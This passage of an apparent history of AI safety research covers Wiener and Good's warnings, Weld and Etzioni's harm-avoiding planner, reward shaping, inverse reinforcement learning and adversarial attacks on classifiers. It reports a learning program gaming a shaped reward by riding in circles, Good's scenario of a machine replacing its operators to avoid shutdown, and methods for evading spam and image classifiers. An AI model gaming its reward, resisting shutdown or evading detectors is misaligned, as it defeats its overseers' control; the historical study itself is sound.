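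Wiener and Samuel agreed that any disaster would be people's own fault. Wiener told his interviewer in 1964 that if people turned out to be less smart than their machines, the result would be suicide, not assassination. He saw this as a reason to take great care in setting a machine's goals, while Samuel thought it meant people should stop blaming machines. Samuel complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He was one of the founders of machine learning and had by then known about the misspecified objective for twenty years, but he still treated it as an accusation against computers rather than a problem in designing them.

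### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, was much more hopeful about machines than Wiener. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, meaning one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the first such machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" and be the last invention people need ever make.

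He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the next sentence, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* also quotes, he called it curious that people made this point so seldom outside science fiction.

The condition is close to circular. Good did not expect people to know how to control the machine, so they would have to ask it. But a machine that gives honest advice about its own control is already largely under control, and Good did not explain how its builders would achieve that. The paper is mostly about how groups of brain cells might produce thought, and the warning takes up only half a sentence. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers often cut even that.

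In other writings Good came closer to Wiener's concern. By 1959 he was arguing that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving people. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) also challenged the kind of argument Samuel had used. He recalled that people at computing conferences had often said a computer does only what it is programmed to do, except when it goes wrong. He thought this was becoming less convincing now that computers played checkers and proved theorems.

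Good's main example was an elegant new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, explained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) that people had found the proof in 1956 by working through a set of rules by hand, before anyone had written the program. He said that people retelling the story had come to credit the proof to a computer. Good also guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. Sceptics had reason to be cautious about claims like these, but the question of control was real even if his date was too early.

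### What followed before 1990

Neither warning seems to have led to a research programme, a grant or a course before 1990. Muehlhauser's timeline runs to 1993 and lists essays, novels and further arguments, but no organised research. Burden and colleagues date the start of formal work to the 2000s. Both sources are histories of ideas, and Muehlhauser says his timeline is incomplete. A seminar or a small grant could therefore be missing from them, though a sizeable programme is less likely to be.

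In a 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes, Good proposed an association to consider the implications of ultraintelligent machines, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He also explained why cutting the power might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. His readers included Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 that an ultraintelligent machine might save humanity or make it redundant. But the timeline mentions no such association, and in 1982 Good was still looking for a way to design an ethical machine. He considered building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve the philosophical problems.

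Wiener had a far larger audience, but it mostly debated unemployment, the loss of human autonomy and what makes people different from computers (Hong 2004). In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, the historian Hong treats the *Science* article as a symbol of a new way of thinking about people and machines. Social critics such as Lewis Mumford led the debate, and they had no reason to study how to write a goal for a learning program.

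AI researchers did not regard Wiener as a member of their field. When a philosopher criticized the field by quoting Wiener's overoptimistic remarks about chess programs, Papert replied in the 1968 memo that the matter was unimportant because Wiener "is not a leader in programmed Artificial Intelligence". Papert was writing at MIT, where Wiener had taught for over forty years. He was discussing chess, not the 1960 warning, but researchers who saw Wiener as an outsider on what programs could do were unlikely to let him choose their problems.

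David Johnson and Arthur Kobler also warned, in *Science*, that people were handing computers decisions they couldn't define, and that military systems might leave no time for human judgement. Some computer people complained that the two must think computer owners were stupid or suicidal. Burck, who reported this, thought the warning one-sided but worth heeding. He added that military and computer experts were already studying the problems raised by the computers' speed. If he was right, some research did address one part of Wiener's argument, though Burck named no project and did not link the work to Wiener.

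Neither Wiener nor Good had given researchers much to work on. Wiener wanted human understanding of machines to grow as fast as the machines' performance, and he urged scientists to keep asking where their work was leading, but he proposed no method for either. In 1964 he suggested building systems that predict the results of pushing the nuclear button in many circumstances, instead of systems that tell people when to push it. That was still advice to governments more than a problem a graduate student could take on. AI researchers had a more workable problem by 1994, when Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni published a method for agents to avoid harmful side effects.

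## Weld and Etzioni's 1994 method for agents that avoid harm

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, opened *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) with two examples of machines that do damage while following an order. A robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the traffic. A softbot, or software robot, told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents without backing them up. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, the people giving these orders left out something they cared about.

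The title comes from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction, and takes priority over obeying orders. Weld and Etzioni subtitled their paper "a call to arms" and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe. They presented it at AAAI's 1994 conference, and the NSF and the US Navy's research office helped pay for the work. So established researchers could publish on AI safety, at least in the broad sense, at one of the field's main conferences two decades before the open letter. Weld and Etzioni turned Asimov's law into a problem that classical planning, a standard technique of the time, could handle.

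### Two constraints on a plan

A classical planner starts with a description of the world, a goal, and a list of actions, along with what each action requires and changes. It then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Suppose the goal is to print a compressed file. The planner produces a plan to uncompress the file and print it, but the file stays uncompressed afterward because the goal didn't include compressing it again. Similarly, a planner with the goal of freeing disk space would not favor a plan that spares the user's documents.

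Weld and Etzioni chose two narrow constraints that an ordinary planner could check quickly. They had considered scoring every state of the world, so that harm would lower the score, but the agent would then have to find the best plan instead of any plan that works. In the worst case, it would have to examine every possible plan. Having the agent prove in a general logic that each action was harmless would also take too long.

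The first is `dont-disturb(C)`, where C is a statement that may contain variables, such as "file f is on tape or still exists on the disk". Replacing f with a particular file gives an instance of C. A plan satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if every instance that is true at the start stays true after every action. In symbols, let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the j-th action, and let θ be any way of filling in the variables. If W₀ implies Cθ, then Wⱼ must imply Cθ for every j.

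Under the second, `restore(C)`, every instance of C that was true at the start must be true after the last action, unless the goal requires it to be false. With `restore(compressed(f))`, the agent can uncompress files along the way but must recompress them by the end of the plan.

The agent should put `dont-disturb` above its orders, and its orders above `restore`. If it can free disk space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse. If it can carry out an order only by leaving a file uncompressed, it should still carry out the order.

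Both constraints measure harm from the state in which the agent found the world. If C states that all of a user's files are private and one file is already public, the agent may leave it public. This choice also keeps the constraints from contradicting each other. Two ordinary rules about what must be true can conflict, and no general procedure can detect every such conflict. But an agent that does nothing disturbs nothing, so it can always satisfy any set of `dont-disturb` constraints. (One of the paper's illustrations of this is mistaken. Weld and Etzioni wrote that a constraint on the statement "P and not P" stops the agent from changing whether P is true. By their own definition it forbids nothing, since no instance of that statement is ever true. Separate constraints on P and on not-P would do the job.)

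### What the planner does about paper.tex

In the paper's main example, the softbot needs to free disk space under the constraint that every file must be on tape or still on the disk. The planner considers deleting paper.tex, a document nobody has backed up.

Before adding an action to the plan, the planner checks each of the action's effects against each constraint to work out when they would conflict. For example, deleting paper.tex removes it from the disk, which violates the constraint unless the file is on tape. Since it isn't, the planner has to try one of four repairs.

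The softbot can disavow the conflict if the effect was already true when it received the order. It could therefore delete a scratch file it had created itself, because that file didn't exist at the start, but it couldn't use this rule to delete paper.tex, which did exist then.

The planner can confront an effect that happens only under some condition by making sure that condition is false. For example, a copy command can destroy an older file only if the two files have the same name, so the planner can pick an unused name. Deleting paper.tex has no such condition, so the file is always lost.

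The softbot can evade the conflict by making another part of the constraint true. Here, it can write paper.tex to tape first and then safely delete the file.

Finally, the softbot can refuse to add the action and look for another way to free space. For paper.tex, the only remaining options are to archive the file or refuse the action. Refusing the action doesn't necessarily mean refusing the user's order, because the softbot may find other files that are already on tape. It refuses the order only when it has no safe plan.

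The check takes little computation, and its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni found it harder to estimate how the constraints would affect the search as a whole. The constraints might speed it up by ruling out some actions, but they might also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan, or keep it from ever stopping.

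To handle `restore`, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without accounting for tidiness, then adds steps to clean up whatever the plan disturbed. If it can't find a way to clean up one thing, it skips that and tries the next. Cleaning up can also make a new mess, as when wiping a counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner has to check the cleaning steps too.

The method's weak point is its first stage, where the planner may choose an action whose mess can't be undone, even though another action would have left none. Weld and Etzioni admitted this, but reported that it had not happened in the cases they had looked at. They thought this was because most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible. Those cases offer little reassurance about most of the harms people worry about, which can't be undone.

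### What the method takes for granted

The guarantee holds only under the usual assumptions of classical planning, which are that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, nobody else changes anything, and every action has exactly the effects in its description.

The second assumption can fail even on an office computer. Suppose the softbot copies paper.tex to tape, the user then adds a page, and the softbot deletes the file. The plan satisfies the constraint because paper.tex is recorded as being on tape, but the user loses the new page. The planner also needs a full list of each action's effects. If the description of filling a pothole omits the oil slick, no check will find it.

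Even if all three assumptions hold, someone has to write the constraint C and can get it wrong. The constraint on paper.tex only requires the file to exist, not to keep its contents. A softbot could empty the file and keep the name, freeing just as much space without violating the constraint. The user could add a constraint to protect the contents, but would have to think of it first. Weld and Etzioni's method does address objectives that leave something out, but it depends on people knowing what is missing.

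Weld and Etzioni acknowledged most of these limitations. They didn't claim to have found the right way to formalise Asimov's law, and they ended with a list of open questions, above all how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information. They also mostly set aside the part of the law that forbids allowing harm through inaction. An agent could, in principle, enforce the same constraints on its user, but they guessed that people would find this extremely annoying. With incomplete information, such an agent might also spend all its time checking for danger and never do any work.

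The paper is AI safety only in the broad sense, because nothing in it requires a highly intelligent machine or deals with one that resists being switched off. But Weld and Etzioni gave researchers a definition to criticise and an algorithm to improve, which Wiener and Good had not done.

### Who answered the call

Diana Gordon, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, studied agents that learn. A designer can't foresee every situation, so an agent must be able to change its plan, but the new plan may no longer be safe. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000), she called an agent "Asimovian" if, after adapting, it can check reasonably quickly that it still has the properties its users require. She presented this as an answer to Weld and Etzioni. Since Asimov's law was too general to test, she proposed replacing it with specific properties such as "Never delete a user's file."

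Gordon wrote each agent's plan as a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states with conditions for moving between them. A program called a model checker can search all the states an agent might reach and report any sequence of actions that breaks a rule. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of agents, and an agent in the field may have to recheck its plan quickly. Gordon proved that some ways of changing a plan never break certain kinds of rule, so the agent can skip the check. For other changes, she wrote algorithms that recheck only what the change could have affected. In her tests, one algorithm was up to half a billion times faster than checking everything again.

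Gordon's running example was a lander and two rovers on another planet, and she described their plans as simplified. The speed-up therefore doesn't show that the method would work on a large system. But she also had real failures in mind, such as one in 1991, when AT&T tried to relieve an electricity shortage in New York by putting its own generators on the local grid. The company lost its power, its telephone network failed, and air travel stopped across the country. People had made that change by hand, and Gordon expected software to make more such changes in future.

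Gordon had introduced the idea two years earlier at ICML, in *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (1998). A search for "safety" in paper titles would miss it.

Pynadath and Tambe (2001) described *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* in its subtitle as a response to the call to arms. They dropped the assumption that actions have predictable effects and used Markov decision processes, models in which an action leads to each possible next state with some probability and earns a reward. A standard algorithm finds the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected reward. Pynadath and Tambe changed the algorithm so that the policy also obeys safety constraints, and proved the new version correct.

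They tried it on Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that, among other things, rescheduled meetings for their users. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, explain why users needed constraints. Users often knew things about themselves that the designer didn't, but few could express these as rewards and probabilities. They could instead fill in a form that forbade or required a state or an action. Some forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime. Others insisted on making the decision themselves if they were in their office when a meeting was due.

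Forbidding a state means that the probability of ever reaching it must be exactly zero. If the constraints rule out every action in some state, the agent must also avoid that state and any earlier action that might lead to it. This is as strict as `dont-disturb`, and harder to satisfy when actions have uncertain outcomes, because no policy qualifies if every available action carries even a tiny risk of the forbidden outcome. The problem is manageable in the calendar example, where the harm at stake was a missed lunch.

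AAAI held a meeting on safe learning agents in 2002, and workshops on safety and security in systems of many agents ran from 2004 to 2006. *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* (Barley, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2009) collected 23 papers from the workshops and included Weld and Etzioni's paper, then fifteen years old. *Asimovian Multiagents* (Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues) applied Asimov's laws to teams of people and software agents.

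The papers that openly took up Asimov's law or the call to arms look like the work of a small circle over fifteen years, which is a weak response to a call addressed to the whole field. Four papers followed Gordon's own two, counting the reprint, and Milind Tambe was an author of three of them. Gordon, by then Diana Spears, co-edited the 2009 volume with Paul Scerri. Etzioni, Tambe and Spears also sat on the panel on long-term AI futures that AAAI convened in 2008. Other papers will have cited the 1994 paper in passing.

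### Side effects after 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) raised the same problem in machine learning under a new name, "avoiding negative side effects". They imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. A designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but the researchers doubted that anyone could list everything in a room that a robot might damage.

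"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites Weld and Etzioni only near the end, in a list of earlier calls for work on safety, and remarks that their 1994 paper deals mainly with classical planning. Its section on side effects doesn't mention them, but credits an informal discussion of "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong from 2012. "Concrete Problems" also notes that there was less prior work on wrong objectives than on safe exploration or unfamiliar inputs. It suggests this might be because side effects matter more in complex environments, which earlier agents rarely faced.

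The older method needs the list that Amodei and colleagues wanted to avoid, which was a reason to pass over it. But 22 years earlier, Weld and Etzioni had defined a plan without side effects and shown how to compute one, and a reader could not learn this from the 2016 section.

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change in general. The simplest version measures how far the world has moved from its initial state and subtracts that distance from the agent's reward. They pointed out that the agent would then resist every change, including changes that other people make. `dont-disturb` would have the same fault if Weld and Etzioni had not assumed that the agent was alone. If a colleague set out to delete an old file, the agent could satisfy the constraint only by stopping the colleague.

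A better version compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The agent is then not held responsible for changes that would have happened anyway, but "doing nothing" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may do more harm than one that carries on. The choice of distance measure also matters, since a spinning fan may count as constant change under one measure and no change under another.

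A penalty also gives a weaker guarantee than a constraint. The agent weighs it against the reward for its task, so a large enough reward can justify breaking the vase, whereas no order could justify violating `dont-disturb`. But a penalty lets the agent do minor damage when the task is worth it. Weld and Etzioni, who remarked that making an omelette means breaking some eggs, had left such trade-offs as an open question.

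Much of the later work concerns irreversible changes, which `restore` handled worst. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a simulated test in which an agent has to cross a small grid without changing its surroundings irreversibly. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes judging damage by what the agent could still do afterwards. In inverse reward design, the agent treats its reward as an incomplete statement of what the designer wanted, and so avoids some side effects that the designer forgot to mention.

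In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) blamed side effects on the assumption that an agent has complete knowledge, which Weld and Etzioni had most wanted to remove. Any model of a complex environment leaves something out, so an agent may cause harm that its model doesn't include. It therefore has to learn about side effects, for instance from people who point them out. Twenty-six years after Weld and Etzioni's call to arms, Saisubramanian and colleagues called the subject "an emerging research topic".

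Recently some roboticists have gone back to explicit rules, now written in English. *AutoRT* (2024) sets out a "robot constitution" adapted from Asimov. It drops the clause about inaction, which Weld and Etzioni had also found unworkable. It also ranks the robot's own protection above obedience, because users were likely to ask for things that would damage it. Other rules forbid the robot to handle knives or lift anything heavier than a book. A language model can apply these rules to objects that no programmer listed, which a classical planner could not do, but nobody can prove that the model will apply them correctly.

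Researchers therefore test the models instead. *ARC* (2026) summarises results from ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark that measures how well models understand physical danger. The models did better with written descriptions than with video, and none reasoned adequately about a particular robot's physical limits.

The basic structure of the 1994 method is still in use. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) defines a plan as goal-reaching if it ends in a goal state, and as law-compliant if none of its actions breaks the law. As with `dont-disturb`, the second condition applies to every step and is separate from the goal. Unlike in the 1994 method, the robot sees its surroundings only through cameras and other sensors, and has to work out what the law requires.

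## Safety research done under other names

Weld and Etzioni's circle was small, but many other researchers before 2015 worked on preventing machines from doing damage, though they didn't call it AI safety. Software safety engineers studied how a program could cause a machine to injure someone. Specialists in robust control designed controllers that stay stable even when the mathematical model of an aircraft or a chemical plant is somewhat wrong. Others worked on verification, on safe exploration or on machine ethics, the attempt to write moral rules a program can follow. If all of this counts as safety research, the claim that the field neglected safety may be little more than a confusion about labels.

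### What two literature reviews found

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of 383 papers supports this view. In November 2023 they searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus. To be included, a paper had to mention AI or machine learning, contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and refer to some stage in a system's life, from design to removal. The search found 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They dropped papers that didn't give a need for safe AI as part of their motivation or that applied only to one narrow use.

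The rest fell into eight types of risk. Noisy data was the most common, followed by poor monitoring, misspecified requirements and weak control over what a system does, which includes goals that don't match people's preferences. Then came unsafe exploration, deliberate attacks, data that change over time and, last, undesirable behaviour such as resisting correction.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that most of this research extends older engineering practice. Work on safe reinforcement learning resembles control theory, work on noisy data resembles reliability engineering, and work on attacks resembles computer security. They want AI safety researchers to draw on these traditions and to welcome people who aren't worried about human extinction.

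AI safety research resembles older safety engineering, but that doesn't show that AI researchers were doing such work before 2015. The yearly chart in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review starts in 2015 and shows growth from 2016, which they attribute partly to the spread of deep learning. Much of the older engineering they cite concerns aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They also note that earlier research on simulated agents was mostly about technical problems in reinforcement learning, and that explicit attempts to match machines' goals to people's came later.

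Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on self-driving vehicles in *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence*. They searched for papers on AI and vehicle safety from any year and kept 59, the oldest from 1987. They found none from 1991 to 2002, one a year from 2003 to 2005, two between 2006 and 2011, five in 2012 and none in 2013. Of the 59 papers, 48 presented AI as a way to make driving safer, for instance by spotting pedestrians, and 11 treated it as a possible danger.

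The early literature was larger than these numbers suggest. To qualify, a paper had to contain the word "safety" along with a term for autonomous vehicles and either "artificial intelligence", "machine intelligence" or "machine learning". A 1995 paper on keeping an "intelligent vehicle" in its lane with a "neural network" would not have qualified. The drop from 4,870 search results to 59 papers is also weak evidence that such work was rare, because most of the discarded results came from one database that couldn't limit the search to titles, abstracts and keywords.

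Research on verifying AI systems is just as hard to count. Stock, Dunkelau and Mashkoor (2024), in *Application of AI to formal methods*, found 457 papers from more than fifty years that used AI to help with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification. They tried to exclude research that verifies AI systems, so their count doesn't measure early safety work. They also complained that the two kinds of research share most of the same key phrases.

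Critics can object that the older research was small and disconnected, and that its authors weren't thinking about highly capable machines. Defenders reply that several of these lines of research later became central to AI safety, whatever their authors intended. Neither answer holds for all of the research, because reward design, inverse reinforcement learning and attacks on learned classifiers had quite different histories.

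### The bicycle that rode in circles

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an untrained program may almost never reach it. Programmers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the part of each lap that brought it nearer to the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

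Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a theorem prompted by such failures, illustrates the problem with a small numerical example. A program must move through four places in a row to reach a goal beyond the last one. Each move between places costs 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To encourage progress, the programmer adds 3 points for every forward move between places. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still costs 1, so going forward and back again earns 1 point. The program can therefore always score higher by going forward and back once more before finishing.

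The theorem comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The programmer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′, the program then receives an additional reward of

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the program multiplies a reward for each step it waits. Ng and colleagues proved that the same policies are best with and without the additional reward, whatever potentials the programmer chooses.

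Suppose the four places in the example have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also has a potential of 9, and γ is 1, so that delay doesn't matter. A forward move still brings a bonus of 3, but a backward move now brings a penalty of 3. The two cancel, and a lap lowers the score by 2 points, as it did before the programmer added anything.

| Route | Original reward | With 3 points per forward move | With potentials |
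|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One lap, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten laps, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

Adding potentials raises every route's score by 9 points, so the ranking of routes stays the same. The program gains a place's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, so the net gain is the goal's potential minus the starting place's, or 9 − 0.

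Circling also earns nothing extra when later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, moving from a place with potential 0 to one with potential 3 earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3, but this comes one step later, so at the start it is worth 0.9 × −3 = −2.7.

The general proof, as Klassen presents it, starts with the long-run value of each action in the original problem and subtracts the potential of the state in which the program takes that action. The resulting values satisfy the equation that defines the best long-run values in the modified problem. Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so the best action in that state is the same in both problems.

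Ng and colleagues also showed that, unless the programmer knows more about the environment, any bonus that doesn't come from a potential may make a worse policy look best. They traced several well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses of this kind, and gave methods for building potentials from the distance to a goal or from a series of subgoals.

Here a misspecified objective appeared in a running program, and a proof of how to avoid it followed within a year. Wiener could describe such failures only in stories and thought experiments. But the theorem covers only the rewards that a programmer adds for guidance, and it assumes the original reward is correct. If the owner of Wiener's bottle factory had shaped his machine's reward with potentials, the machine might have learned faster but would still have made too many bottles.

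Neither paper was written to address a safety problem. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted a program that could ride a bicycle without going in circles. Any reinforcement learning researcher would want a program to do its task, whether or not they worried about harm. Calling reward shaping a safety programme would therefore be a stretch, even in the broad sense, but it does show that some AI researchers had studied how a badly chosen reward goes wrong.

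### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning addresses where the original reward should come from, which the theorem leaves open. The programmer lets a program watch somebody do the task and work out what reward that person seems to be pursuing, instead of writing a reward by hand. Russell introduced the problem in 1998, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

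In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) then described all the rewards that could explain a given policy and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Two require the complete policy, while the third needs only a limited number of observed runs, which is closer to what an observer of real behaviour would have.

They wanted the reward because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A program that copies a driver's steering has nothing to copy on a road the driver never took, but it can work out what to do there if it knows how the driver weighs speed against safety.

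The method assumes that the person is behaving optimally, so each choice limits what the reward could be. Suppose a driver takes a 12-minute route instead of an 8-minute one that passes a school. If each minute of driving lowers the reward by 1 point, passing the school must lower it by at least 4. But the driver would make the same choice whether passing the school lowered it by 5 points or 500. The choice even fits a reward of zero for everything, because every route would then be optimal.

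Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for all three algorithms. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This turns the search into a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. It also means guessing how strongly the driver feels. On its own, the rule favours the largest penalty for passing the school that the programmer allows, though the driver may only mildly dislike the traffic there.

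The shaping theorem explains why more observation may not help. Adding a potential-based reward never changes which behaviour is best, so nobody can tell by watching an optimal driver whether such a reward is part of the driver's goal. Ng and Russell co-wrote both papers, so at least these two lines of research were closely connected.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed how a program can imitate an expert without knowing the true reward. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as speed and distance from the next car, with unknown weights. If the program's average total for each feature matches the expert's, both earn the same reward whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance after a small number of rounds, even though it may never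 recover the expert's reward. This is enough for copying a skill, but it is less useful for finding out what people want in situations that the expert never demonstrated.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the best example for the claim that older work became central to AI safety. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without being told what it is. In 2017 *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cited both Ng and Russell's paper and the priorities document that accompanied the open letter. Ng and Russell's paper was also one of the 11 influential papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose as starting points for tracing the safety literature. Training chatbots on human feedback uses a related idea, since a program infers a reward from people's judgements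 instead of receiving one from a programmer.

In 2000, Ng and Russell proposed two uses for inverse reinforcement learning: teaching machines skills by example and finding out what reward a natural system is maximising. Neither was about safety. Ng later dismissed worries about superintelligence, so he clearly didn't need to share them to do the work. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore shows that useful technical work on controlling highly capable machines was possible fifteen years before the open letter, but not that the field was paying attention to the problem.

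The early papers on inverse reinforcement learning had not solved the problem of ruling out a reward that is the same for every state and action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still has to rule it out, and does so partly by adding constraints and partly by choosing a reward that separates the demonstrators from a policy known or assumed to be much worse.

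### From spam filters to image networks

Research on attacks against learned classifiers began in response to spammers, who had learned to get past filters by inserting harmless words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated this as a game between a filter and a spammer and worked out the best move for each.

Researchers used a naive Bayes spam filter, which was the standard kind at the time. It gives each word a score based on how much more common the word is in spam than in ordinary mail, adds up the scores, and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer who knows the scores can add the words most typical of ordinary mail until the total drops below the threshold.

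Dalvi and colleagues tested this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of which were spam. The ordinary filter missed 94. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. The researchers then built a filter that checked whether an innocent-looking message was what a spammer would have produced by disguising spam. When the spammer added words, this filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one 164.

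The new filter was given exact information about how the spammer would behave, while the spammer assumed that the filter was an ordinary one. When the researchers let both sides adapt over many rounds of the word-adding game, the two sides never reached a stable result. The filter began to treat the spammer's camouflage words as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and the filter went back to treating them as innocent.

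In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer who doesn't know a filter's scores but can send test messages to see which ones get through. The spammer starts with a blocked message and an accepted one, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time. When the filter's decision changes, the last feature changed must have mattered. For filters that add up weighted scores, Lowd and Meek proved that if the features are continuous quantities, an attacker can find a nearly optimal disguise with a manageable number of tests. If each feature is simply present or absent, as words are, the attacker can still find a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes as necessary. They admitted that solving spammers' problems might seem counterproductive, but thought that finding a filter's weaknesses was the only way to fix them.

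Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms would have missed the 2004 paper, because its abstract and keywords don't contain "machine learning" or any of the three safety words. Yet *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes a growing field that followed from it. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues classified attacks by whether they corrupt the data a system learns from or the inputs it later judges. In 2007 NeurIPS held a workshop on learning in the presence of adversaries, and a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* followed. An annual workshop on AI and security reached its tenth edition in 2017.

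Biggio and Roli took part in this history and want credit for it, but they also describe a mistake by researchers on their side of the field. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector for malicious PDF files that, unlike the early spam filters, did not simply add up scores. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it, which they took as a sign that such classifiers were robust. Biggio's group suspected that the attack was too weak. They calculated which small changes to an input would lower its maliciousness score fastest, repeated the step, and evaded both this kind of classifier and neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same strategy to show that PDF detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

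In the same year, a group of deep learning researchers found the weakness while studying how neural networks represent what they have learned (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). They took a picture that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give it a wrong label of their choice. They succeeded with every picture they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich", though the average change was less than 1% of the range of pixel values and people could hardly see it.

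Szegedy and colleagues also found that the altered pictures often fooled other networks. Changes designed to fool one network that read handwritten digits made a second, smaller network misread 20% of the images, while random noise about one and a half times as large caused no errors. An attacker may therefore be able to fool a system without having access to it. Biggio's group had reached a similar conclusion by training a substitute classifier and attacking that.

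*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that the flaw behind these results, often thought peculiar to deep networks, also affects linear classifiers, which add up weighted scores. Spam researchers had known this for a decade. According to Biggio and Roli, deep learning researchers later rediscovered other known results. For example, one defence for image networks failed against an attack developed on a substitute classifier, an idea Biggio's group had already published.

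Of the three lines, this one is the strongest evidence against the charge of neglect in the broad sense. Before 2015 it had its own workshops, a classification of threats, and attacks on neural networks. But it did not start early, since spammers were already beating filters in daily use when Dalvi and colleagues wrote that researchers had paid little attention to the presence of an adversary. They were also concerned with outsiders who deceive a machine, and a classifier that nobody could fool would not solve Wiener's problem of a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal.

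The objection that the older lines of research were unconnected is also fair here, at least for deep learning. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing adversarial examples in neural networks, and its introduction doesn't mention the work on spam.

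## The Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, 2000 to 2014

Most of the people who worked on AI safety in the narrow sense before 2015 were employed by a small American charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, or by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty. They were outside computer science, where most of the people who studied reward shaping and spam filters had jobs.

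### Two institutes and their money

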